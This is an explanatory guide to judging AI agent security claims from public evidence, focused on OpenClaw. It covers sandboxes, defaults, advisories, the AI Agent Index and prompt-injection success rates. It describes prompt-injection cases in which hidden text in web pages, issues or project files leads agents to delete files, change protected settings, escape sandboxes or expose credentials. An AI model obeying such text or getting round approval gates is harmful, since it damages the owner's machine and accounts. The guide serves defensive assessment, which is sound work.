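# Evaluating security claims about AI agent software without hands-on testing

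## What is being judged, and what evidence is there without running the software?

AI agent software lets a language model act through tools such as a shell (a text interface for giving commands to a computer), files, a browser or messaging accounts. An agent with a shell can delete files on its own, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does damage only when somebody follows it. Anyone considering installing an agent, or letting staff install one, has reason to ask what protects the machine and the accounts when the model makes a mistake or an outsider manipulates it.

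Many analysts judge an agent's security by desk assessment, which means they rely on published material and do not run or attack the software. One reason is cost. A fair test of a single agent takes a spare machine, dummy accounts on several chat services, paid access to a model and someone who knows how to break in. With a closed, hosted product, the analyst cannot see the code and can probe only what the vendor exposes. Probing a company's servers without permission may also breach its terms of service and the law on computer misuse. Few buyers could attack even a dozen agents, while *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) screened 95 candidates and pointed to another list of more than 600.

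OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people install on their own machines and talk to through Telegram, Discord, Slack or another chat service. A single developer, Peter Steinberger, created it (Binns, 2026, *OpenClaw and Moltbook*). *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) traces its names: Clawdbot at its release in November 2025, Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, and OpenClaw from 29 January. When the project was two months old, the blogger Simon Willison reported that it had over 114,000 stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like. In February Steinberger announced that he was moving to OpenAI and planned to hand the project to a foundation. Version 2.0, released at the end of August, moved stored conversations into a database and added shared cloud sessions (Pogorelec, 2026, *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves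 your sessions into SQLite*). OpenClaw is close to ideal for desk assessment because it has far more public evidence than most agents. Its source code is public, the documentation for individual past versions is still online, and researchers filed 470 advisories (published notices of vulnerabilities) against it in under three months.

### From a message to a shell command

Suppose a colleague asks an OpenClaw agent on Telegram how much disk space is left on the office machine. To answer, the agent has to run a shell command, `df -h`.

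The message first reaches a channel adapter, the code that connects OpenClaw to Telegram. As Suwansathit and colleagues describe the design, the adapter checks the sender against a list of permitted people, works out which conversation the message belongs to, and passes the message to the Gateway. The Gateway is the central process that authenticates connections and queues work. On most channels, a stranger who messages the agent directly gets a pairing code instead of an answer.

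Next the program assembles a prompt. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, this combines a base prompt, instructions from skills, context files and any settings for the particular run. The prompt also includes the earlier conversation. Skills are instruction files, often written by third parties, that tell the model how to do some kind of task. Plugins are code that can add text to the prompt or block a tool call before it takes effect. Stored memory is the saved conversation and the files that the program reloads on later turns.

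All this reaches the model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell its owner's instructions from other text that looks like instructions. This makes prompt injection possible, where a model treats text in a message, page or file as an instruction and follows it against its user's interest.

The model cannot run anything. It returns either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request, in this case for the tool `exec` with the command `df -h`. The surrounding program checks that the request has the right form, then separately determines where the command runs and whether it needs permission.

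A command can run in a sandbox (an isolated environment meant to limit what the agent's commands can reach), on the Gateway's own machine, or on a "node", another device that the user has paired. By default, it runs in the sandbox if one is active and on the Gateway's machine otherwise. The permission rules can be set to refuse every command, run only those on an allowlist, ask a human about the rest, or run everything. According to OpenClaw's *Exec tool*, as it stood in November 2026, sandboxing is off by default and commands on the host need no approval. A default installation would therefore run `df -h`, or a command to erase the home folder, immediately on the owner's machine.

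The output goes back to the model, which may request another tool or write the answer. The program saves the exchange and can include the saved text in the next prompt, so an injected instruction can persist beyond the message that carried it.

Suppose the colleague instead asks for a summary of a web page whose author has hidden an instruction in it. The request passes the sender check because the colleague is a permitted sender, and the hidden instruction reaches the model along with the rest of the page. If the model obeys it, only the permission rules and the sandbox limit what it can do to the machine. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes most failures as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked", and advises users to assume that the model can be manipulated and to limit the damage.

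The adapter, the permission rules and the sandbox are ordinary software, so a patient reader can learn a good deal about them from documents and code. But reading cannot settle whether the model will obey a given piece of hostile text, because that depends on the model's behaviour.

### The five parts of a security claim

A security claim is a statement that a system has, or lacks, a protection against a stated attacker under stated conditions. Many public claims are less specific. Willison (2026) quotes the founder of AI.com, who promoted the site as an "easy-to-use and secure implementation of OpenClaw". The slogan doesn't specify whom the site is secure against or in what respect. A checkable claim has five parts: the property, the attacker, the configuration, the version and the date. The common assurance that an agent "runs securely in a sandbox" can illustrate what happens when each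 is missing.

The word "sandbox" covers different kinds of enclosure. Docker (2026), whose software isolates programs from one another, offers to run all of OpenClaw inside a small virtual machine. A network proxy outside the agent's reach supplies the secret keys for the model service, so the agent never holds them. OpenClaw's own sandbox encloses less. In OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, the documentation for version 2026.6.9, the Gateway stays on the host and only tool execution moves inside, and the developers call the result "not a perfect security boundary". The sandbox built into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, restricts shell commands but does not cover everything else that runs in a session. The analyst therefore has to ask what the sandbox is supposed to prevent. The relevant evidence is where the keys are kept for key theft, which host folders are accessible from inside the sandbox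 for reading private files, and the network setting for sending data out. OpenClaw's Docker containers have no network access by default.

The relevant evidence depends on who the attacker is. For a stranger on Telegram, it is the code that checks senders, with the sandbox as a second layer of protection. The sender check does not stop someone who plants instructions in a web page the agent reads, so protection against that attacker depends mostly on the sandbox. For another user of the same Gateway, the documentation alone is almost enough to assess the claim. OpenClaw's trust model covers one person or a team whose members trust each other, and everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority. The developers never promised to prevent one such user from misusing another's agent.

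**Configuration.** Public documentation can show that OpenClaw has a sandbox, but not whether a particular installation runs in it. OpenClaw's *Modes, scope, and backend* lists three modes: `off`, which is the default; `non-main`, which leaves the agent's main conversation outside the sandbox; and `all`. An administrator can also take a single chat out of the sandbox. Checking an actual installation therefore requires its settings, which the public documentation does not contain. OpenClaw's *Security* opens by stating that the software ships with "conservative defaults", and the examples that follow concern network exposure and who may talk to the agent. The description is fair on those points, but it would badly mislead a reader who took it to cover shell commands, which run without approval by default.

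The **version** matters because current documentation may not describe how an earlier release behaves. OSV's *CVE-2026-42434* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a sandbox escape in OpenClaw from version 2026.4.5 up to, but not including, 2026.4.10. An agent inside the sandbox could ask for its command to run on a node, and OpenClaw sent it there. According to the current documentation, an active sandbox rejects this request. A reader who applied that statement to version 2026.4.7 would be wrong, however carefully the owner had configured the sandbox.

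**Date.** The date matters as well as the version, because the evidence can change while the software stays the same. The record for that escape dates from 5 May 2026, so an analyst who searched the CVE list in April for version 2026.4.7 could not have found it there. Old statements about defaults can also mislead. In February, OSV's *GHSA-7f4q-9rqh-x36p*, an advisory about the part of OpenClaw that runs commands on Macs, described the default as denying commands. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, in the documentation for version 2026.5.7, gives the opposite default for commands on the Gateway's machine and on nodes. The advisory has a narrower scope, so the difference does not prove that the developers reversed a setting, but it is a reason to check the February statement before relying on it.

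With all five parts in place, the vague assurance might become "In OpenClaw 2026.6.9, with every session in the default Docker sandbox, no extra host folders and no tools allowed outside the sandbox, the author of a web page cannot use the agent's shell commands to read the owner's home folder, according to the public record as of 5 December 2026." This claim may still be false, but an analyst now knows which settings to look up and which advisories would refute it.

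### Who writes the evidence, and why

The developer writes the documentation mainly to help people use the product and partly to promote it, so an admission there, such as that no approval is required by default, is stronger evidence than a reassurance. A system card is the developer's report on the testing and safeguards of a model or agent. The developer has every reason to show that the release was responsible, but the card may contain the only published test results for a closed product. Auditors, usually paid by the vendor, issue certificates confirming that a company follows certain controls, for instance over staff access to customer data. These certificates seldom cover whether a web page can take over the agent.

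Anyone can write on an issue tracker, the public list of bugs and requests that many open projects keep. A user wants a problem fixed but may misdiagnose it, and a researcher may want credit. Code changes come from the project's contributors, who want them accepted, so the description attached to a change can overstate its merits. The changed lines are the most direct evidence because they are the software itself.

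An advisory names a vulnerability, the versions affected and usually the fix. Many OpenClaw advisories are GitHub Security Advisories, known by their GHSA numbers, which a project can publish without outside coordination. OSV's *GHSA-98hh-7ghg-x6rq* is typical. It describes a flaw that let someone on Discord approve a pending shell command with permission only to send commands, not to approve them. The advisory names the source files, lists 2026.3.24 as the last affected version and 2026.3.28 as the first fixed one, and identifies the code change that fixed the flaw. Its authors want users to update, but also have some interest in making the flaw look contained.

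Most advisories carry a CVSS score, a severity rating from 0 to 10 that a formula derives from stated properties of the vulnerability, such as whether the attacker needs an account. The score is less objective than it looks, because the same flaw can score differently under different versions of the formula. OSV's *GHSA-3x3x-h76w-hp98* rates one OpenClaw flaw 7.1, "High", under version 3.1 and 6.0, "Medium", under version 4.0. The newer version accounts for special conditions that must hold before the attack works, and the scorer recorded one. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62228* (2026), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates another OpenClaw flaw 8.8 under the older version and 7.7 under the newer. A company that rushes out fixes for anything above 8 would treat that flaw as urgent only if it used the older score.

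The people who report flaws have interests too. The security firm AISLE advertises itself as the leading source of OpenClaw disclosures and promotes the AI system behind its findings on the same page. It therefore has a reason to find many flaws and present them as serious, though that doesn't make any particular finding false. Outside auditors have a reputation to protect and a sponsor who usually sets the scope. *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), from the news aggregator ClawBeat, reports that the security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, none of them critical, under an initiative of OpenAI, the company Steinberger had joined. An analyst should ask who chose what the auditors examined before reading much into the absence of critical findings.

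### Where reading ends and testing begins

Desk assessment can include a detailed reading of the source code. Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw Threat Model* cites individual source files and reports that OpenClaw kept access keys and login tokens in unencrypted files, a finding that doesn't require running the program. It also warns that other users of the computer "may" be able to read OpenClaw's data folder. "May" is the right word here because the answer depends on the permissions set on each machine.

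It is sensible to separate reading from testing by whether the agent's own code runs. An analyst who traces a command through the code, compares two versions or runs a scanner over the source text is still reading. Starting the agent, running the project's test suite or sending even one harmless prompt to a hosted demo is testing. Published work does not always fit this division. Staufer and colleagues did no experimental testing, but they opened accounts and used demos where they could to look at the agents' interfaces. An analyst who relies on what they saw should label it as observation of running software and give the date of the observation.

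## What can documentation show about an agent's security?

The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues published in academic conference proceedings in June 2026, is the most complete desk assessment of AI agents to date. It is a good test of how much an analyst can learn from documentation, because the team relied almost entirely on published material and explained in detail how they interpreted it.

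### The AI Agent Index

Staufer and colleagues filled in 45 fields for each of 30 widely used agents, 1,350 fields in all, ranging from price and legal ownership to sandboxing and known incidents. They drew on documentation, websites, demos, published papers and governance documents, and ran no experiments. Even for open-source agents, they read the documentation but not the code. Seven annotators each took a group of fields across all 30 agents, so the same person judged a given field for every agent. A second annotator reviewed each entry, and the team settled the 37 discrepancies by discussion. Finally, they used a language model with web search to look for errors, and a person checked its findings.

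A discrepancy rate below 3% suggests that the annotators seldom misread their sources. It is weaker evidence that they found everything, because a reviewer who checks an entry against its source may never see a page that the first annotator missed. The developers could have filled such gaps. The team wrote to every company on 12 December 2025 and allowed four weeks for corrections, which included Christmas and New Year. About 23% replied in some form, but only 4 of 30 offered substantive comments, so for most of the agents, nobody with inside knowledge has corrected the record in any detail.

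Eight of the 45 fields concern safety. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, the press release for the Index, lists them as guardrails, sandboxing, risk evaluation, safety evaluations, third-party testing, benchmarks, bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws) and known incidents. Across 30 agents, that makes 240 entries, and the annotators found no public information for 135 of them. They found documentation of a sandbox or similar isolation for 9 agents. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Eighteen agents had bug bounties or other channels for reporting vulnerabilities.

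Only four agents had a system card of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That number depends on what qualifies as an agent's own card. The count is two in the paper's case study of ChatGPT Agent, and the sample entry for Claude Code points to the card for the underlying model, Opus 4.5, which has a section on agentic misuse. A model's card describes the model under its developer's test conditions, but an agent adds tools, memory and permission rules that can make an attack easier or harder.

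The total of "135 of 240" measures how much developers disclose. It is a poor guide to how well any one agent resists attack, because not all eight fields describe protections. The benchmarks field records how capable the agent is, which has little to do with whether a stranger can hijack it, and an empty field for known incidents may be a good sign. Disclosure also varies widely. According to the conference version of the *2025 AI Agent Index*, Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had information in just one.

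Anyone who quotes the Index should also check which version a figure comes from. The press release gives browser agents the highest share of empty safety fields, at 64%, followed by business agents at 63%. One version of the paper has the same ranking and gives the browser figure as 67 of 104 fields. But the Index covers only five browser agents with eight fields each, or 40 fields in total, so somebody must have swapped the labels. The conference version puts business agents first, at 69 of 104, and browser agents second, at 24 of 40. The number of empty fields across the whole Index also rose from 198 in the press release to 227, and the number of agents with known incidents or reported concerns rose from five to eight.

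In early December 2026, the AI Agent Index's website still presented the 2025 edition, which the Index's *Further Details* describes as a snapshot of 31 December 2025. OpenClaw was about a month old on that date and is not among the edition's 95 candidates. That edition therefore has no findings about OpenClaw, but an analyst can still apply the Index's method to it.

### "None found" and "None"

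The annotators used "None" when they confirmed an absence, for instance because a developer's documentation states that the product has no such feature. They used "None found" when they looked for public information and did not find any, which does not confirm an absence.

The difference is large for sandboxing. For hosted products, annotators were instructed to look for specific details of containment "beyond general infrastructure". A company could run every customer's agent in a separate virtual machine, mention only that it uses a secure cloud, and have an empty sandboxing field. The Index's 9 of 30 is therefore a minimum for the number of agents with some isolation, and some of the other 21 may have it too.

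Missing documentation is some evidence that a protection doesn't exist, and it is stronger evidence when the developer would have been likely to document the protection. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of all agents have a sandbox, 80% of developers with a sandbox document it, and nobody documents a sandbox they don't have. Out of 100 agents, 10 would have an undocumented sandbox and 50 would have none, so an agent with no sandbox documentation would have a 10 in 60 chance, about 17%, of having a sandbox. If only 30% of developers with a sandbox documented it, the chance would rise to 35 in 85, or about 41%.

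When documentation leaves something out, the analyst should ask whether the developer would normally publish it. A company that paid for an independent test and did well has a strong reason to advertise the result, so if it mentions no third-party testing, that is some evidence that it has no flattering result to report. But a company may keep its attack detection rules secret because publishing them would help attackers, so the analyst can infer very little from their absence. Many vendors also share security reports only with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, in which case a buyer can ask for them.

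When a protection depends on the user pressing something, missing documentation is itself a defect, because the protection is of little use if the user cannot find out that it exists. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the agents, even though these agents can act on their own. The products may well have an undocumented stop button.

"None found" easily turns into "None" when people repeat it. The AI Agent Index's own home page states that 23 of 30 agents "have no third-party testing", where the paper has no third-party testing *information*. Something similar seems to have happened with HubSpot's Breeze, a set of agents for sales, marketing and customer service that is one of the four agents without a documented way to stop them. Adversa AI's *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks*, a profile by a security company, cites the Index and states flatly that no such mechanism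 "exists" for an individual running agent. A careful analyst would write that, as of a given date, a search of named pages found no description of one, so that the next reader could repeat the search.

### Design, default, option and intention

When documentation does describe a protection, the analyst has to work out what kind of statement the description is. The Index's sample entry for Claude Code contains four kinds within a few pages.

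Staufer and colleagues report that Claude Code can write to its starting folder and anything beneath it, but nowhere else. This is a statement of design, because it describes what the software permits, whoever installs it. Such a statement is valuable because a single reproducible case of the agent writing elsewhere without permission is enough to refute it. With an open-source agent, the analyst can also look for the code that enforces the limit. Claude Code's entry lists it as closed source, so the analyst has to trust the developer's claim or look for reports of a bypass.

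The same entry describes Claude Code as read-only by default, with explicit approval required for editing files and running commands. This is good evidence about a fresh installation of the documented version, but much weaker evidence about one whose settings the user may have changed. Claude Code also has an auto-approve mode, in which it can take a series of steps without asking, and a programmer tired of approving each action might well turn it on.

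The sandbox for shell commands is optional. Users turn it on with `/sandbox`, and as with OpenClaw's sandbox, the documentation cannot show who has done so. Options are easy to mistake for protections already in force, because "supports sandboxing" is true of every copy of the software, including those whose users have never turned the sandbox on. The Index found the same pattern among business products, where 7 of 13 described guardrails that customers could set up but no sandboxing or containment.

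Intentions are the weakest of the four. On watermarking, which means marking generated media so that others can recognise it, the entry quotes Anthropic as continuing to work with industry and academia to "explore and stay abreast of technological developments". This does not commit Anthropic to any particular feature. Security pages contain many such sentences, often in the present tense. "We are committed to protecting your data" is an intention, and "designed to prevent unauthorised access" is usually one too, because it describes what the engineers were aiming at.

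Documentation can make more than one kind of statement about a single feature. According to Staufer and colleagues, people who build a Breeze agent choose whether its actions need approval, and approval is required by default. Yet agents that start automatically, for example when a customer record changes, can operate in the background without approval. Adversa AI's profile likewise describes a review setting that is on by default for tools that write data, alongside automatic agents that need no approval for each run. The default seems to protect a person who is present while the agent runs. The analyst should ask HubSpot specifically whether it also protects against a hostile message that sets off a workflow when no one is watching.

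### What certificates cover

Companies that sell to other companies often answer security questions with certificates. Staufer and colleagues found no documented compliance standards for 5 of 30 agents, while documentation of safety testing was missing much more often. The standards cited most often are SOC 2 and ISO 27001.

SOC 2 is an auditor's report, not a certificate. The company describes a system and its controls, and an accounting firm gives an opinion on those controls using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report always covers security, and the company may add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the correct processing of data. A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. The auditor might check, for example,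 that departing employees lost their access promptly, that someone approved each code change, and that staff followed the procedure after an incident.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company has to identify its risks, choose controls for them, justify any controls it leaves out, and keep reviewing the whole system. An outside body audits the system and issues a certificate, normally valid for three years with yearly checks. Each certificate has a stated scope, which may be the whole company or a single department.

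Both are useful evidence for certain claims about hosted products. For example, a recent Type II report that covers the relevant system is directly relevant to a buyer's worry that a vendor's employees might browse customer records. However, neither standard prescribes a test for prompt injection, so a company can control staff access well and still sell an agent that an attacker can trick into forwarding a customer's files. The newer ISO 42001, which several agent developers also list, deals with AI specifically, but it too is a standard for how an organisation manages its work. For a user of OpenClaw, a certificate for someone else's data centre is almost no evidence about the machine where the agent runs its commands.

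Staufer and colleagues report, for example, that HubSpot lists SOC 2, GDPR (the European data protection law) and HIPAA (an American law on health information). They also report that the security firm Packetlabs carried out a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break in, but that HubSpot gives no method or results. Without these, the reader cannot tell whether the testers tried prompt injection, how long they spent, which agents they attacked, or whether HubSpot fixed what they found.

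HubSpot's own pages do not supply the missing details. HubSpot's *Breeze Agents* describes 14 agents and gives each the same three labels under "Security Controls": a risk management framework from the US standards institute NIST, and a checklist and a top-ten list of risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. These documents describe risks and how to manage them, so their names alone do not identify any control. The agent that emails sales prospects has the same labels as the one that turns call transcripts into notes, although a hijacked email sender could do far more harm. Another HubSpot page names two of the controls behind the labels: the model provider retains no data, and no customer data is used to train third-party models. Both are useful, but neither would stop a prompt injection.

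In a marketing case study, the tester, Packetlabs, says HubSpot's primary objective was the confidentiality of customer data and good access control for its staff. It is uncertain whether this is the test the Index refers to. If it is, its focus was closer to the concerns of SOC 2 than to the threat of hostile documents.

Adversa AI's profile does report results. It states that Packetlabs found low overall risk and that prompt injection was "not fully remediated". For the second finding it cites the Index, among other pages, but Staufer and colleagues write that HubSpot provided no results. Adversa may have seen something that the Index's compilers missed, but an analyst should not rely on either finding until someone produces the test report. The profile also gives Breeze an overall risk score of 4.01, while the comment beside that score gives 2.93. It attributes most of its attack-surface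 ratings to "class-level evidence only", which presumably means evidence about this type of product and not about Breeze itself.

This matters mainly because Adversa's scores have been reported beyond its own website. A June 2026 news report on the same scoring scheme, Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026), said in its headline that only 11% of agents "survive a single hostile document". At least for Breeze, the "security test" was a desk assessment. The Breeze profile cites vendor documentation, a vulnerability record, the Index and other published pages, but no test by Adversa. A reader of the headline would naturally imagine that someone had sent hostile documents to 100 agents and counted how many survived.

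### Reading an attack-success rate

Some protections work only some of the time, so documentation cannot describe a fixed effect for them. Claude Code's entry in the Index mentions two examples: training that teaches the model to refuse malicious instructions, and classifiers, which are programs that scan incoming text for likely attacks. Evaluating such protections requires a measurement of how often they work, and for closed products the only published one is often in a system card. It is usually an attack-success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack achieved a stated goal under stated conditions.

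The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than its predecessor, Opus 5, on every prompt injection evaluation in the card. This compares the two models but doesn't give the level of risk. A model that falls for 10% of attacks is better than one that falls for 20%, but either rate would be too high for most people to let the model read their email unsupervised. The next sentence of the summary warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions. Anyone who copies the first sentence into an assessment needs to check the body of the card for the actual rates and the circumstances in which the warning applies.

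The analyst also needs to know who the attacker was. The same summary reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested. The attacker in that test is the user, who asks the agent to do something harmful, whereas in a prompt injection a third party attacks the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a similar distinction, with separate sections for prompt injection and for jailbreaks, where a user tries to talk the model out of its restrictions. A low jailbreak rate therefore doesn't show that an agent can resist attacks from hostile web pages.

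Test results also depend on the conditions. Anthropic tested how Opus 5.5 behaves as an agent in Claude Code and in computer use, where the model operates a screen much as a person would. The tests left out the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in production, so the results may make the finished product look worse than it is. Anthropic also used its own setups. Someone who runs the same model inside OpenClaw has different tools and instructions, and possibly different safeguards, so the figures do not apply there.

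An earlier card, published by Anthropic in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6, shows how much the conditions can matter. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported its prompt injection figures. In a restricted coding environment, the attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Because all four figures are attack success rates for the same model, someone selling or criticizing it could cite whichever one supports their case.

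The number of attempts is the part that readers most often overlook. Suppose a card gives a rate of 1% per attempt, which sounds reassuring. The chance that one attempt fails is 0.99. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one success is therefore

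1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

If each attack attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1%, that chance is about 10% after 10 attempts and over 99% after 500. An agent that reads incoming email may face hundreds of attempts without its owner noticing any of them.

The Opus 4.6 figures show that real attempts can be far from independent. At a success rate of 17.8% per attempt, eight independent attempts would give a 79% chance of at least one success, and 200 would make success practically certain. Anthropic's figure after 200 attempts was only 78.6%. The most likely explanation is that some attack scenarios worked easily while others hardly ever worked, so repeating the harder ones added little. In the extreme case, a 1% average could come from one scenario in 100 that always succeeds and 99 that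 never do. Trying one randomly chosen scenario 100 times would then still give a 1% chance of success, whereas 100 independent attempts at 1% each would give 63%.

Attempts also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. People learn from failed attempts, and they can practise on other models. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on a public competition to break AI agents, Zou (2025) reported that between 15% and 50% of attacks that worked on one model also worked on others. An attacker who starts with an attack that has already succeeded several times will probably do better than the average success rate in a card. Zou also criticised tests that use a fixed set of attacks, because they give a false sense of security. An analyst therefore needs to check whether the testers adapted their attacks to the model or replayed an old collection.

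Zou's figures need the same care because the summary of the talk gives both an attack-success rate of 100% and a rate of one violation in every 25 chats, or 4%. These are consistent if 100% is the share of agents that somebody broke at least once and 4% is the share of chats that produced a violation. At 4% per attempt, 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 98% of the time, so a large competition could be expected to break every agent.

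If an attacker does not care whom they hit, it hardly matters whether attacks succeed independently of one another. If 10,000 people's agents each read the same hostile page once and the attack success rate is 1%, the expected number of hijacked agents is 100, whether the successes are random or all fall on users with one particular setting. The owner of a single agent and a company with thousands of them should therefore interpret the same rate differently.

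A success rate of zero is also hard to interpret without a sample size. If an attack's true success rate against an agent were 1%, there would still be a 13% chance that 200 independent attempts would all fail. Zero successes in 200 attempts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. The coding result for Opus 4.6 is good evidence that this attack seldom works in that environment, but it cannot show that the attack never works, let alone that a different one would fail.

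Finally, the model in the card may not be the one that answers. Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, passes some requests to an older one. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing firm Artificial Analysis evaluated it, Claude Opus 4.8 produced the answer on roughly 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. A hosted agent could do the same without the user noticing, and an attack-success rate for Fable 5 alone would not apply to those answers. Cards also change, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, includes a change log. An analyst who quotes a rate should also record the model, set-up, safeguards, number of attempts and date of the card.

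## Who decides what counts as a vulnerability in an agent?

The developer usually decides whether a successful attack exposes a vulnerability that deserves an advisory and a fix. The developer does this by publishing a trust model, which states who and what the software treats as trusted and which boundaries the developer promises to defend. An attack-success rate does not settle whether an attack exposes such a vulnerability.

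If an OpenClaw agent deletes its owner's home folder, the same loss may or may not count as a vulnerability, depending on how it happened. If a stranger on Telegram sent the command and got past the sender check, the software has a flaw, because the developers promised that the check would keep strangers out. If the owner had exposed the agent to the public internet against the documentation's advice, the developers would call the loss user error. If a permitted colleague asked for a summary of a web page that contained the command, the deletion is an accepted risk on a default installation.

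### What OpenClaw promises to defend

In May 2026, OpenClaw still described a single-user assistant. In September, its trust model drew one boundary around each Gateway and the person or team using it. Little inside that boundary is private. By default, an agent with tools that runs outside a sandbox can search and read every conversation on the Gateway, including other users'. Anyone who can edit the settings folder counts as a trusted operator. People who expect hostile users should run separate Gateways, ideally on separate machines.

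The agent runs host commands without approval by default, which the developers call "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". If an owner turns approvals on, the developers still regard them only as a guardrail for the operator's intentions, because the approval check does not model every way a program can load more code. They recommend sandboxing and separate hosts for strong protection.

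The same page lists findings the developers commonly close without action. Many of the exclusions are hard to object to. One covers a missing web security header on a Gateway that only its own machine can reach. Another covers signature checks for a Discord feature whose code is not in the project, which suggests the developers receive a fair number of careless reports. Others cover reports that assume hostile users on a shared Gateway, or that treat a conversation's identifier as a password.

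The important exclusion is for "prompt-injection-only chains without a policy, auth, or sandbox bypass". A chain is the series of steps in an attack. Under this exclusion, an attack in which a web page makes the agent delete files is not a vulnerability unless it also defeats a permission rule, a login check or a sandbox. An older copy of OpenClaw's security policy excluded prompt injection without that qualification.

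### When a manipulated model does count

The qualification explains GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr, an advisory that might otherwise look like a contradiction. Published in the GitHub Advisory Database as *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), it concerns a tool that lets the agent change the Gateway's settings. The developers manually maintained a list of settings that the model must not change, but did not keep it up to date as they added settings to the software. A model under an attacker's influence could then change settings that governed command execution, network security and credential forwarding, and the changes could survive a restart.

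Version 2026.4.23 reversed the logic. The model may now change only a short list of harmless settings, and the software rejects everything else.

The attack begins with prompt injection or another compromise of the model, and only the owner's agent can access the tool. The advisory still keeps the severity at "high", and its CVSS metrics give a score of 8.8. The stated reason is that the model "is not a trusted principal" and the guard was the explicit boundary between the model and the operator. Getting past the guard meant bypassing a policy, so the case met the condition in the exclusion.

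The developers would thus publish an advisory if a hostile web page got the agent to alter a protected setting, but close the report if the same page got a default installation to erase the home folder. The rule is consistent, but it depends on whether the software behaved as the developers promised, and the owner may well care more about losing the folder.

On a default installation, a manipulated model could presumably edit the settings file with a shell command instead of the guarded tool. If so, the guard mainly protects owners who have restricted the shell. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy*, which covers another personal agent, excludes reports of this type because showing that another tool can reach a file "adds nothing" if the terminal can already reach it. The developers of Hermes Agent might therefore have closed a report like GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr, which OpenClaw's developers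 rated high severity.

### Must a report show a broken promise?

Developers have a good reason to call something a vulnerability only if it breaks a promise they made about the software's security. If every harmful act by a manipulated model were a vulnerability, every version of every agent would be affected, and developers would have no fixed version to list in an advisory.

Nous Research takes this reasoning furthest. Its policy names the operating system as the only security boundary against a hostile model. Hermes Agent has an approval gate that looks for destructive shell commands, but there are endless ways to write the same command in a shell, so someone will always find one that the gate misses. Publishing an advisory for each bypass might lead users to think that the next release had solved the problem. Nous Research welcomes reports of bypasses as ordinary issues but doesn't call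 them vulnerabilities. This approach is candid and useful because users learn not to rely on the gate.

Developers do treat some attacks that involve prompt injection as vulnerabilities, and the dispute is over injection that crosses no other security boundary. MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591* describes a flaw in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that works only if the model follows instructions in a hostile project. The flaw counts as a vulnerability because Codex could then run a file-writing command without requesting the required approval. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-55607* describes an escape from Claude Code's sandbox that also needed injected text to work reliably. At the Black Hat security conference, researchers showed that text in a GitHub issue could lead Claude Code to run an attacker's code and expose credentials. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that Anthropic assigned a CVE.

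Critics reply that the missing boundary is the problem. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* objects that outside content can steer what OpenClaw plans and does "without policy mediation". A person whose agent forwards private files to a stranger suffers the same harm whether or not the developer promised to prevent it. A rule based on promises also favours developers who promise less, because their agents will collect fewer advisories than identically behaving agents with more ambitious trust models.

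The critics are also right that the exclusions lower the public count by design. Nous Research's policy explicitly rules out advisories for items outside its scope. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much this lowers the total, because closed reports often stay private. An advisory total at best counts the violations of a vendor's security commitments that people found and published.

### The trust prompt in Claude Code

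People have had the same argument in more detail about Claude Code, which asks whether the user trusts a folder before it starts work there. A project folder can contain a file that tells the agent to start MCP servers, which are programs that give it extra tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. To start one, the agent runs a command that the project's author chose, and that command runs with the user's full privileges.

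Anthropic puts the security boundary at the trust prompt. According to Adversa AI's *TrustFall* (2026), Anthropic treated a project's command that ran before the prompt as a vulnerability, which received a CVE, but considered one that ran afterwards to be intended behaviour. Adversa AI accepts Anthropic's right to draw the line there but disputes that users give informed consent. Before version 2.1, the prompt warned that the project could run code through MCP and offered to disable it. The version Adversa AI examined asked only whether the user had created the project or trusted it.

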